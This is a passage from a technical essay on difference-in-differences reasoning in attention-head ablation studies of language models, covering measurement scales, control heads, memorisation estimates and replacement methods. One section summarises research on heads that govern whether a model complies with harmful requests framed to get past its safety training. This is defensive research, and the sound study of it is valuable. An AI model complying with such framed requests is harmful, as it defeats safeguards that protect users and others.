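The DiD equals $S_1$ if ablating the head does the same general damage in both conditions and the head has no specific role in the comparison condition. The first requirement is the parallel-trends assumption. It concerns a model that has all the general damage of losing the head but keeps the head's specific contribution. Nobody can run that model, so the design again has a missing cell.

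The assumption is more plausible for some comparisons than for others. Two tasks may differ in how easily any disturbance upsets them. Equal damage is more plausible for a base model and its descendant, because they share an architecture and much of what they have learned. But $S_0$ may well not be zero, because the head may do the same job in both models. In that case, the DiD measures how much tuning changed the head's role. With a matched control, the researcher assumes instead that removing the control components does as much general damage as removing the chosen ones.

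### How the scale can reverse the answer

Whether an ablation damages two models equally also depends on the scale used to measure the damage. Suppose, in another invented example, that an ablation takes a base model from 50% to 30% correct and the model tuned from it from 95% to 80%. The base model loses 20 percentage points and the tuned model loses 15, so the DiD is −5 points, and the ablated part seems to matter less after tuning.

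The answer reverses on the log-odds scale. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The base model's odds fall from 1 to 0.43, a loss of 0.85 in log-odds. The tuned model's odds fall from 19 to 4, a loss of 1.56. The DiD is +0.71, so the part seems to matter more after tuning.

| Scale | Base effect | Tuned effect | DiD |
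|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points correct | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Logarithm of accuracy | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.34 |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 1.56 | +0.71 |
| Logarithm of error rate, sign reversed | 0.34 | 1.39 | +1.05 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but each scale implies a different value for the missing cell. If general damage lowers both models by the same number of percentage points, the tuned model should have fallen to 75%, so its actual 80% is better than expected. If it instead divides both models' odds by the same factor, the tuned model should have fallen only to 89%, so 80% is worse than expected.

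Economists know this problem from logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a sum of terms. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, point out that the interaction effect on the probability can have the opposite sign to the interaction coefficient. With two yes-or-no factors, the effect on the probability is a double difference, for which Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give the formula. Without other variables, it is

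$$F(\beta_0+\beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_{12}) - F(\beta_0+\beta_1) - F(\beta_0+\beta_2) + F(\beta_0)$$

where $F$ converts log-odds into a probability. In the example, $\beta_0$ is 0 for the intact base model, $\beta_1$ is 2.94 for tuning, $\beta_2$ is −0.85 for ablation and the interaction coefficient $\beta_{12}$ is −0.71. The formula gives 0.80 − 0.95 − 0.30 + 0.50, or +0.05. (Both signs are the reverse of the DiDs above because the regression codes the ablated model as 1.)

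The exponential of 0.71 is about 2.04, which is the ratio of two odds ratios, 4.75 for the tuned model and 2.33 for the base model. Researchers are sometimes tempted to report such a figure as an odds ratio. Norton and colleagues report that 72 articles in 13 economics journals between 1980 and 2000 used interaction terms in models of this kind, and that none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

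Puhani (2012), in *The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term*, objects that the DiD in probabilities is not the treatment effect either, because one first has to subtract the DiD that would have appeared without any treatment effect. In the example, if the only damage were general and equal in log-odds, the base model would lose 20 points and the tuned model only 6, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 100%. The DiD would then be −14 points. The observed DiD is −5, so the specific effect is +9 points of extra loss, the gap between the tuned model's expected 89% and its actual 80%. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls the part that comes only from the logistic curve "mechanical" and the remainder "conceptual".

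Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, argues that both answers, −5 and +9, are legitimate but rest on different assumptions. The double difference is the treatment effect if trends are parallel in probabilities, and Puhani's quantity is the treatment effect if they are parallel in log-odds. Trends generally cannot be parallel in both unless the two groups start at the same level or the comparison group does not change.

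### When the scale does not matter

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves the order of the scores if and only if the whole distribution of scores, not just the average, moves in parallel. For an ablation, this means that general damage would have to change the share of prompts scoring below any given value by the same amount in both conditions.

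They show that this happens in essentially three situations. First, the two conditions may have identical distributions of scores, both when the model is intact and after general damage, as random assignment would ensure. Second, general damage may leave both distributions unchanged. Third, the prompts may be a mixture, with some behaving identically in the two conditions and the rest unaffected by general damage. Only the third situation needs a DiD, because in the first the researcher could compare the two ablated scores directly, and in the second the plain ablation effect would be enough.

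Preference tuning is meant to change a model's scores, so a base model and its tuned version will rarely meet these conditions. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the economics literature, likewise says that in most settings without random assignment, whether parallel trends hold will probably depend on the scale used to measure the outcome.

The theorem is about rescaling each prompt's score before averaging. A right-or-wrong score has two values, so rescaling it only relabels them and cannot break parallel trends. The reversal in the example comes from taking the log-odds of average accuracy. The theorem would apply directly if 95% and 80% were the probabilities the tuned model gave to the right answer on each prompt.

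A simpler check on the sign of the DiD needs only the four averages. The DiD is the gap between the conditions when the models are intact minus the gap when they are ablated. Rescaling can change the size of either gap but cannot turn a positive gap into a negative one. If the tuned model scores higher than the base model when intact and lower when ablated, the DiD is therefore positive on every increasing scale. This would happen if the tuned model fell from 95% to 25% while the base model fell from 50% to 30%. If the ablation lowers both scores and the tuned model stays ahead throughout, as in the example with the reversal, some scales will give a positive DiD and others a negative one. A matched control on the same task and model avoids this problem because both ablations start from the same intact score.

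### Choosing a scale

Simonsohn advises choosing the measure to fit the research question. He imagines a school that texts the parents of students who miss homework, and a researcher who asks whether this helps good students less. If the question is how many more students will get an A, the estimate should include the ceiling effect, since good students were going to get an A anyway. If grades are only a proxy for how involved the students are, the ceiling effect is a nuisance and the log-odds coefficient is the better measure.

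The same distinction applies to ablations. Percentage points suit a practical question, such as how many more dangerous requests a model will answer without a certain head. Log-odds suit a question about mechanism, such as whether tuning made the model's preference for refusing depend more on that head. Log-probability, which Huang used for the copying heads, suits questions about how well a model predicts text. It counts a fall from 2% to 1% as heavily as a fall from 100% to 50%, so rare words can dominate the average.

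Language models offer something that economists lack here. In a logistic regression on human choices, the quantity underneath the yes-or-no outcome is hypothetical. When a language model chooses between two candidate tokens, the margin is that quantity, and a researcher can read it on every prompt. It has no ceiling at 100%. The drawback is that it can change a great deal without any change in behaviour, since a model whose margin falls from 8 to 5 still almost always gives the same answer. (The average margin is also not the log-odds of average accuracy, so the two may disagree when prompts vary in difficulty.)

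Measuring the effect in margins or in probabilities often leads to the same conclusion. In the example with four prompts, the DiD in margins was positive. For a prompt with the average margins, the probability of the target against the alternative falls by 5.8 percentage points in the tuned model and 2.3 in the base model, so the DiD in probability is also positive.

### When the scales disagree

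Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever sign they prefer. If another reasonable scale gives the opposite sign, they should report both results along with the four cells. In the example, they could say that the ablation raises the tuned model's error rate from 5% to 20% and the base model's from 50% to 70%. The tuned model's increase is smaller in percentage points (15 versus 20) but larger as a ratio (4 versus 1.4). Saying only that the part matters more, or less, after tuning would leave out one of these comparisons.

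Researchers can also look for evidence about how general damage behaves. Barkowski suggests that economists use trends from before the treatment to judge which scale is right. The nearest equivalent in a network is to remove random components. Suppose this takes the base model from 50% to 45%. If the tuned model falls from 95% to 90%, general damage is parallel in percentage points, and if it falls only to 94%, the damage is parallel in log-odds. In the log-odds case, a researcher would have reason to expect 89% after the original ablation and to treat the further fall to 80% as specific. This evidence is indirect, because Roth and Sant'Anna warn that parallel trends before a treatment are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends after it, and random removals that do little damage may be a poor guide to an ablation that does a lot.

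Some scales imply impossible results, which rules them out. If the condition of interest starts at 15% and the comparison falls by 20 points, parallel trends in percentage points predicts an accuracy of −5%. Roth and Sant'Anna use this idea to build a statistical test for whole distributions. When they apply it to American states that raised their minimum wage between 2007 and 2015, the predicted number of workers earning roughly $5 to $7 an hour is negative. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that parallel trends holds on every scale (p < 0.001). For 2010 to 2015 the test does not reject that hypothesis (p = 0.29), but they caution that passing the test does not establish that the choice of scale is harmless.

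Another option is to choose prompts on which both models have the same intact score. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does this by keeping only items that each checkpoint gets right. No increasing rescaling of accuracy can then reverse the sign of the difference-in-differences estimate. But two models that both score 100% may have very different margins, and the one with larger margins can absorb more damage before its answers change. Matching on margins would address this, but the matched prompts may be unusual for one of the models.

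### A cell that really is missing

Some questions about language models have the same structure as the minimum-wage study. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) ask how much a model memorises the texts in its training data. They define memorisation as the model's score on a training text minus the score it would have had without training on that text. They can't obtain the second score by switching off part of the model, because the text's influence is mixed into the weights with the influence of everything else the model trained on.

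A model gets better at predicting text in general as training goes on, so an improvement on a training text is only partly memorisation. To subtract the general improvement, Lesci and colleagues use texts held out from training. Their estimate for texts that the model trained on at step $g$, measured at a later checkpoint $c$, is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

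where $\bar Y$ is the average log-probability the model gives to a whole text, $g-1$ is the step just before training on the texts in question, and ∞ marks the held-out texts. If the training texts improved by 30 nats and the held-out texts by 25, the estimate would be 5 nats.

Parallel trends here means that the model would have improved as much on the training texts as on the held-out ones if it had not trained on them. No anticipation means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. A near-copy of the text earlier in the data could break this assumption, which is one reason to use deduplicated data, as Lesci and colleagues do.

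A simpler method is to compare the two groups only at checkpoint $c$. This works if both groups are random draws from the same collection, but developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training texts and not from the held-out ones, or deliberately hold out difficult texts. The DiD allows for a constant difference in difficulty between the groups. It is also more precise if a text's scores before and after training have a correlation above 0.5, which is likely because a text full of rare words is hard to predict at any stage. If the split is random, the scale matters little, because this is the case of identical distributions that Roth and Sant'Anna describe.

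Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order. Their sample had 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts. Pythia's developers had released a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, so Lesci and colleagues treated all texts used in the same 1,000 training steps as one group. Their estimates of instantaneous memorisation can therefore include up to 1,000 steps of forgetting.

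Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest model showed no lasting memorisation. Memorisation straight after training on a text broadly followed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In all the models, much of this memorisation then faded before levelling off about 25,000 steps later. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups of texts no longer showed a statistically significant effect, and the most recent texts showed the largest. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the high learning rate earlier in training causes the model to overwrite what it has just learned, and that developers should therefore put texts near the start of the data if they do not want them memorised.

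With only about 100 texts in each group, there could be some memorisation even where the estimate is not significant. The estimates are also averages, so the model might still strongly remember a few texts in a group it seems to have forgotten, which matters for privacy. The evidence for the pattern across model sizes is stronger, because the results for the 12-billion-weight model correlated well with those for models as small as 410 million weights. An earlier analysis by Pythia's developers found that a text's position in the data made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods.

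Researchers could try to fill the missing cell by training again without the text. They would need many runs to average out differences in starting weights and data order, and the result would describe what such models memorise on average, which may not hold for the particular model being studied. Another common approach counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it word for word from its opening. Lesci and colleagues point out that this treats the missing score as zero. That is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but a model may complete a short or predictable one correctly without having seen it.

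## Removing attention heads within one trained model

Ablating heads within a single model changes only the heads and keeps the weights and prompts the same. This is the most controlled kind of ablation study because differences in training or architecture cannot explain the result. A researcher can still remove the wrong thing or use a score that does not reflect the damage. Huang examined both problems in GPT-2 small.

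### Zeroing a head before the heads are mixed

In GPT-2 small, the vector at each token position has 768 numbers, and each of a layer's 12 heads outputs 64. The layer lays the 12 outputs end to end, multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream. Writing $z_h$ for the output of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ for the 64 rows of the matrix that multiply it:

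$$[z_1, z_2, \dots, z_{12}]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^h$$

To remove the third head, the researcher has to delete $z_3 W_O^3$ from this sum and leave the other terms alone. The head's slice is numbers 129 to 192 of the input to $W_O$. The researcher attaches a small function, called a hook, that sets this slice to zero just before the multiplication, at every token position. The next steps are to run the model on all the prompts, record the score and detach the hook, after which the model should give exactly its original output. Testing each of the 144 heads takes 144 such runs, plus one for the intact model. (Zero is a drastic choice. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it deliberately as a harsh test, because replacing heads with their averages barely distinguished one group of heads from another.)

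After the multiplication, each output number is a sum over all 12 heads, so the third head no longer has its own slice. Zeroing numbers 129 to 192 at that point removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the third head's in place.

A layer with two heads that output one number each shows the difference. Suppose the heads output 1 and 2, and

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

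If one attention head contributes (1, 3) to the output and a second contributes (4, −2), the output is (5, 1). Correctly removing the first head leaves (4, −2). Setting the first number of the output to zero instead leaves (0, 1), which deletes the second head's 4 and keeps the first head's 3.

Huang found this mistake in existing code and ran the wrong and right versions on the same prompts. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and they shared none of their five most important heads. The correlation is the stronger evidence, since two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have no overlap in their top fives about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001.

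The wrong version still produces a plausible ranking, so a researcher is unlikely to notice the error from the results. Huang wrote automatic tests that directly inspect the input to $W_O$, where the correct hook changes only the requested slice. The faulty hook leaves that input unchanged, even though it changes the model's output.

### Scores at the floor and the ceiling

GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and none of the sums, although the sums only involve numbers from 1 to 20. No ablation can reduce an accuracy of 0%, so on this measure every head has an arithmetic effect of zero. A difference-in-differences estimate based on accuracy would then equal the copying effect, and any head that affected copying would look specific to copying. Copying accuracy can also hide damage, because when the model is very confident of the right word, losing a head can greatly reduce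 that confidence without changing the answer.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can still fall on either task when a head is removed. To compute it, the researcher feeds the model the prompt together with the answer and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the answer. The average was −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%.

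Removing heads can damage a model with little change in accuracy, even when accuracy is far from 0% or 100%. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". OLMoE, an open model that uses about one billion of its seven billion weights for each token, got 58.6% right. Removing five heads that attend strongly to the repeated name changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the margin between the right name and the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95. In most of the model's errors, an ordinary word or punctuation mark outranked both names, so accuracy was a poor measure of how well the model chose between them.

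### Choosing heads and testing them on different prompts

Each head's measured effect is partly noise, so the largest of the 144 effects will tend to be overestimates when measured on the same prompts used to choose the heads. Huang therefore split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and remeasured their effects on the other.

The rankings of all the heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so luck mattered little. The chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the new prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474, while random heads averaged 0.029 nats. The difference of 0.383 nats is a DiD with the random heads as the comparison, although Huang reports the two figures separately. Both halves use the same template, so the split can show whether heads were chosen by chance but not whether they matter only for prompts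 of this form.

The 0.412 nats is the average effect of removing each of the five heads separately. The effect of each random set is also an average of single-head effects. Huang did not remove the five heads together, so the study does not measure their combined effect.

Three of the chosen heads are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. An induction head relies on information that a head in an earlier layer has already moved, so the three in the first layer cannot be induction heads. This makes it doubtful that the chosen heads do the copying themselves, and Huang does not claim that they carry out induction. They may supply something more basic that copying needs.

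Testing heads one at a time becomes expensive in larger models. Picking five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, with every head tested again after each choice, would take about 5,000 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead switch off many random subsets of heads and fit a regression:

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Each entry of $y$ is the model's accuracy with one subset of heads switched off, the matching row of $\Phi$ has a 1 for every head in that subset, and each entry of $x$ is the estimated change in accuracy from losing one head. Lasso, the fitting method, sets most entries of $x$ to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter much for a task. The regression also assumes that the effects of heads roughly add up and treats any interaction between them as noise. Bair and colleagues found heads of comparable importance with up to 50 times fewer evaluations than the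 one-by-one search.

They chose the mathematics heads using 100 GSM8K problems and tested them on the full dataset and a separate arithmetic test. They define a task-specific head as one whose removal harms the target task but has little effect on unrelated ones. However, they searched using only the target task, so they also found the "universal" heads. Searching for the largest DiD would apply both parts of the definition from the start.

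### Copying minus arithmetic

Huang's DiD between the two tasks came out quite differently in GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2. The arithmetic effects in this table are the copying effect minus the DiD:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on copying (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect on arithmetic (nats) | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| DiD (nats) | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Average DiD of random heads (nats) | 0.011 | 0.023 |
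| p-value against random heads | 0.078 | 0.001 |

Huang committed in advance to repeat the GPT-2 experiment once, with 500 prompts per task, and to report the result whatever it was. The chosen heads again had far larger effects on copying than the controls did, but the DiD fell to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets had a DiD at least that large (p = 0.274). This weakens the already modest evidence that the heads in GPT-2 small matter specifically for copying.

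In DistilGPT2 the heads do seem to be specific, because 84% of their effect on copying remains after the subtraction and no random set had as large a DiD. Huang did not repeat this experiment with more prompts. The chosen heads also differ from those in GPT-2 small, so the two results concern different components.

The DiD is hard to interpret because the model starts with a much higher probability of the right answer on copying than on arithmetic. For a prompt with the average log-probability, ablating one of the chosen heads in GPT-2 small typically lowers the probability of the right word from 44% to 29%, and of the right sum from 0.059% to 0.045%. The drop is 15 percentage points for copying and almost zero for arithmetic, so nearly all of the effect on copying looks specific to that task. The share that looks specific is a little over half in log-odds and only a third in log-probability.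 The DiD is positive on all three scales, but depending on the scale, a reader could conclude that the heads are specialized for copying or that they are mostly general.

Removing random heads gives some reason to prefer the log-probability scale. On average, it lowers log-probability by 0.029 nats on copying and 0.018 on arithmetic, so the damage is roughly parallel on this scale. In percentage points, the damage is about 1.2 on copying and 0.001 on arithmetic. But removing the chosen heads has 14 times the effect on copying, so what holds for the mild damage from random heads may not hold for them.

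The other problem is that GPT-2 small cannot add, and no choice of scale solves it. Ablation cannot remove an ability the model does not have, so the loss of 0.273 nats on arithmetic must come from something else, perhaps a lower probability of a number after an equals sign. Subtracting this loss may remove the heads' contribution to predicting text in general. Losing that contribution is a kind of general damage, but it does not show whether the heads are needed for a second task that the model can do. A better comparison would be a task on which GPT-2 does about as well as on copying. Huang did not try other comparison tasks.

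### How closely the control heads should match

Xu ablated attention heads in three models with about a billion active weights, on tasks including the one with Mary and John, and drew ten matched controls at random for most of the ablations. This study removes whole groups of heads at once and replaces their outputs with averages.

The comparison depends on how many random groups of heads serve as controls. In the OLMo model, removing five heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 32 points. Removing the first random group raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu at first called the ratio between the two effects infinite. Across ten random groups, removal lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3, and the ratio became 4.8. Subtracting this average from the 32-point drop gives a DiD of about 25 points. Xu reports ratios throughout, but a ratio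 becomes very large when the control does almost no damage, while the difference remains easy to interpret.

Controls are less informative in the earliest layers. On a task of continuing a series, such as the days of the week, removing the chosen heads from OLMo lowered accuracy by 81 points. Those heads were concentrated in the first layer, and removing random groups of heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average (standard deviation 18.1). The DiD of 23.5 points is only 1.3 standard deviations, so removing another group of early heads could plausibly have lowered accuracy as much.

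Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers. Ablating the layer-matched control heads did little damage, but that result, too, is an average of single-head ablations. Xu's results suggest that removing several early heads at once could be far more harmful, so the GPT-2 comparison is worth repeating with whole groups of heads ablated together.

*Copying Before Suppression (2026)* uses a stricter match. For each chosen head, it finds substitutes in the same layer that are similar on six measurements, such as how much they attend to each name in the prompt and how large their output is. In a model with 160 million weights, it compares the chosen heads with 200 sets of substitutes. On a measure involving two names, the chosen heads had an effect of 0.319 and the strongest set of substitutes had an effect of 0.316 (p = 0.005). On a margin involving three names, the chosen heads had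 an effect of 0.240, smaller than the strongest set's 0.250.

The chosen heads are clearly unusual on the first measure, but some of their substitutes are nearly as important, partly because the matching is strict. Substitutes that attend to the same names and push the output towards the same word may perform the same function. If they do, subtracting their effect removes some of the specific effect along with the general damage. Matching on layer and number alone leaves more of both in the estimate. The stricter control therefore tests only whether these heads matter more than others that behave like them.

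*Start Making Sense(s) (2025)* ablates heads that seem to help a model tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, and compares them with control heads that are also from the same layer. It repeats this comparison through pretraining. A regression coefficient measures how much more harm ablating the chosen heads does than ablating the controls, so each coefficient is a DiD estimate with the control heads as the comparison group. In a model with 14 million weights, ablating the chosen heads did significantly more harm. One of these heads mattered early in pretraining and another later, so studying only the final checkpoint would have given a different picture of the first. In a model with 410 million weights, the extra harm was small when averaged over layers and absent in the layer that distinguished meanings best, possibly because other heads do overlapping work.

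### Heads that respond to content or to abstract relations

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared two groups of heads chosen for different roles. They gave people and language models short scenarios about everyday events. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The correct answer is north, but people got questions of this kind right only 58% of the time, compared with 64% when the object was a distant one, such as a city. Language models made similar mistakes, and Studdiford and Lupyan wanted to know which heads caused the resemblance.

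They worked mainly with Gemma-4-12b, a Google model with 12 billion weights. To classify a head, they ran the model on altered versions of each scenario and patched the head's output from the altered run into the original one. Some alterations changed only the content, such as a mountain for the painting, and left the right answer the same. Others changed the abstract relation, such as south for north, and so changed the right answer. The score for each type of patch is the fall in the margin between the right and wrong answers, and they ranked heads by the content score minus the abstraction score:

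$$(M - M_{\text{content}}) - (M - M_{\text{abstract}}) = M_{\text{abstract}} - M_{\text{content}}$$

Here $M$ is the margin in the original run, and the subscripts mark the patched runs. The ranking uses a difference in differences, so the original margin cancels out. A head can therefore count as content-sensitive because content patches lower the margin or because abstraction patches raise it.

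They then set the top $k$ heads of each group to zero and measured how well the model's margins still correlated with human accuracy. As a control, they removed $k$ random heads, with five draws for each $k$. Removing content-sensitive heads weakened the correlation quickly, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads did no more harm than removing random ones. In their regression, the coefficient for content-sensitive against random heads was −0.21, and for 15 models together it was −0.12. Since every ablation starts from the same intact model, the contrast between two groups of heads is a DiD, though they do not call it one. (The gap varies with $k$, so the coefficient is not simply an average gap.)

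Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that content-sensitive heads make the model's responses resemble people's. However, removing these heads also lowered the model's average margin for the right answer more than removing random heads did, so some of the lost resemblance could be general damage. They also found that content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, whereas they drew the random heads from the whole model. Matching the random heads by layer would show how much of the contrast comes from depth, and subtracting the effect on an unrelated task would help separate out general damage.

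The control also has a problem at large $k$. Studdiford and Lupyan removed up to half of all heads, and they say they drew the random heads from outside both chosen groups. Once $k$ exceeds a third of the heads, the model has too few heads for three separate groups of that size, and at half, the two chosen groups leave none to draw from. This does not affect the comparison at small $k$, where the correlation first falls.

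### Gates trained on a difference

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use optimisation to choose which heads to silence. They multiply each head's output, just before the output matrix, by a gate between 0 and 1. They keep the model's weights fixed and train all the gates together so that the model predicts the answers to a task as well as possible. They train the gates once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays near 1 in both runs, interferes with the task if its gate stays near 0 in both, and is irrelevant if its gate ends up near whichever value it was pushed towards.

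They repeated the fitting with ten random seeds on Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights. Across these fits, 84% of heads facilitated or interfered with a task at least once, but few did so every time. In most of the models, under 5% of heads facilitated the syntax or common-sense task in all ten fits, compared with 18% to 38% for mathematics. Whether a head matters therefore depends a good deal on which other heads are active. An ordinary single-head ablation measures a head's effect with all the others active, and that effect may be quite different when some of them are removed.

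The contrastive version of the method looks for gates that ruin one task and spare another. With $L_F$ as the model's loss on the task to forget and $L_R$ as its loss on the task to retain, the optimiser minimises

$$L_R(G) - L_F(G)$$

over the gates $G$. The damage that the gates do to a task is its loss with them minus its loss in the intact model, where every gate is 1. The DiD is thus

$$\left[L_F(G) - L_F(1)\right] - \left[L_R(G) - L_R(1)\right]$$

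The intact losses do not depend on the gates, so minimising the first expression is the same as maximising the second. Other researchers choose heads and then check whether they are specific, but Nam and colleagues search for the largest DiD directly. (As they print the formula, the pressure on the gates appears in both losses and cancels.)

They used the method to ask whether a model works out a task from examples with the same heads that it uses to follow a written instruction. They took six simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms or plurals, and wrote each in two formats, one with ten examples and one with an instruction and a single example. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, so neither its prompts nor its subject had played a part in the search. These are the accuracies for giving plurals:

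| Format the gates were trained to remove | Prompts with examples | Prompts with an instruction | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 98% → 0% | 98% → 21% | 21 points |
| Instruction | 98% → 92% | 98% → 0% | 92 points |

Nam and colleagues report the accuracies but not the differences between them. Both formats start at 98%, so the sign of the DiD does not depend on the scale. The second set of gates separates the two formats well. The first set does much more harm than the second to the format it was meant to spare, and most of its effect is shared by both formats. Results varied similarly across tasks. Performance in the retained format held up on three of the six tasks when that format was the instruction, and on four when it was the examples.

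Training gates in both directions also gives a crossed design. One set of gates may do more harm in general, and one prompt format may be easier to disrupt, but taking the difference between the two sets' differences removes both effects if they are additive. For plurals, the gates against examples do 21 points more harm to prompts with examples than to prompts with an instruction, and the gates against instructions do 92 points more harm to prompts with an instruction, so the crossed difference is 113 points. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation when one patient has lost the first of two abilities and another patient has lost the second.

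*Cognitive Mirrors (2025)* uses a similar design with ordinary ablation. It associates one group of heads with retrieval and another with recalling knowledge, and nearly silences each group by multiplying its outputs by a factor such as 0.001. It tests both functions with each group silenced and compares the results with those from silencing the same number of random heads. A researcher could compute the crossed DiD from these scores and check it against the random heads.

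### Harmful and harmless requests

A study can also compare kinds of request. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that affect whether a model complies with harmful requests when the surrounding text is designed to get past its safety training. They chose heads using one set of prompts and ablated them on another. Removing the top-ranked heads made the model comply much less often. Turning heads down only partly had weak and inconsistent effects, which predicted the effect of full removal poorly.

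A model that refused every request would also comply less with harmful ones, so lower compliance with harmful requests does not necessarily show that an ablation had a specific effect. Gautam and colleagues therefore applied the same ablations to harmless requests and found that the model's behaviour stayed close to normal. They report both results but do not compute a DiD, which would be the fall in compliance with harmful requests minus the fall with harmless ones. Since the fall with harmless requests was small, the DiD would be nearly as large as the fall with harmful ones.

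This is good evidence against blanket refusal but weaker evidence against general damage, which could shrink a large margin without changing how the model responds to harmless requests. Comparing the margin between refusing and complying on both kinds of request would be a more sensitive test. The reported reduction may also be slightly too large, because Gautam and colleagues tried several ways of shortlisting heads and singled out the one with the strongest effect on the held-out prompts. Measuring the reduction on a third set of prompts would correct for that.

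## Tests of what an ablation disturbs besides its target

Ablating a head changes more than that head's contribution, even when the researcher silences exactly the right slice. The later layers receive a residual stream unlike any in training, and they may compensate for the missing head or produce errors that have little to do with what it computes. A difference-in-differences estimate removes these disturbances only if they are equal in both conditions on the chosen scale. Several studies measure the size of the disturbances, mostly by removing the same component in different ways.

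### What replaces the head's output

A researcher who removes an attention head has to replace its output with something, such as zeros, because later layers still need a vector as input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacements and adds a new one, optimal ablation.

| Method | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | What happens without anything the head adds, including what it adds on every prompt? |
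| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a set of prompts | How much does the head's variation between prompts matter? |
| Resampling | The head's output on another prompt, drawn at random | How much does it matter that the output belongs to this prompt? |
| Counterfactual ablation | The head's output on a version of the prompt with the relevant information changed | How much does that information matter? |
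| Optimal ablation | The constant vector that does the least damage | How well could the model do if the head told it nothing about the prompt? |

Not all papers use these names the same way. *Thinking Sparks!* and most other studies use "mean ablation" in the sense above, but *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" for making a head attend equally to every position up to the current one. The head then outputs the average of its value vectors for those positions, which still carries information about the prompt.

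Zero and mean ablation differ most for a head that makes a constant contribution. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin between refusing and complying on every harmful request, and nothing on harmless ones. Zeroing it lowers the margin on harmful requests by 2.0. Replacing its output with its mean over harmful requests has no effect on those requests, because the output already equals the mean. If the mean is taken over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the replacement adds 1.0 on every request, so the margin falls by 1.0 on harmful requests and rises by 1.0 on harmless ones.

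| Replacement | Effect on harmful requests | Effect on harmless requests | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| One mean over both kinds | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| A separate mean for each kind | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first two rows give the same DiD because each inserts the same value $a$ in both conditions, and the subtraction cancels it: $(2.0 - a) - (0 - a) = 2.0$. A DiD between two tasks can therefore cancel the effect of the replacement value if the researcher uses the same replacement for both tasks and the margin responds linearly to the head's output. Using a separate mean for each task removes the difference that the researcher set out to measure.

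Comparing two models is harder. If tuning had raised a head's constant contribution from 0.5 to 2.0, zeroing the head in both models would give a DiD of 1.5. Replacing it with each model's own mean would change nothing in either model, so the DiD would be zero and mean ablation would miss the whole effect of tuning on that head.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson argue that replacing a head's output can do damage in two ways. It deletes the head's information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. In the sentence about Mary and John, for example, a resampled output might come from a prompt about Alice and Tom and carry information about the wrong names. A vector of zeros can also be misleading, because later layers may never have received one from that head during training.

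To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to normal:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E\left[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $L$ measures the gap between the two. Gradient descent adjusts $a$, starting from the component's mean.

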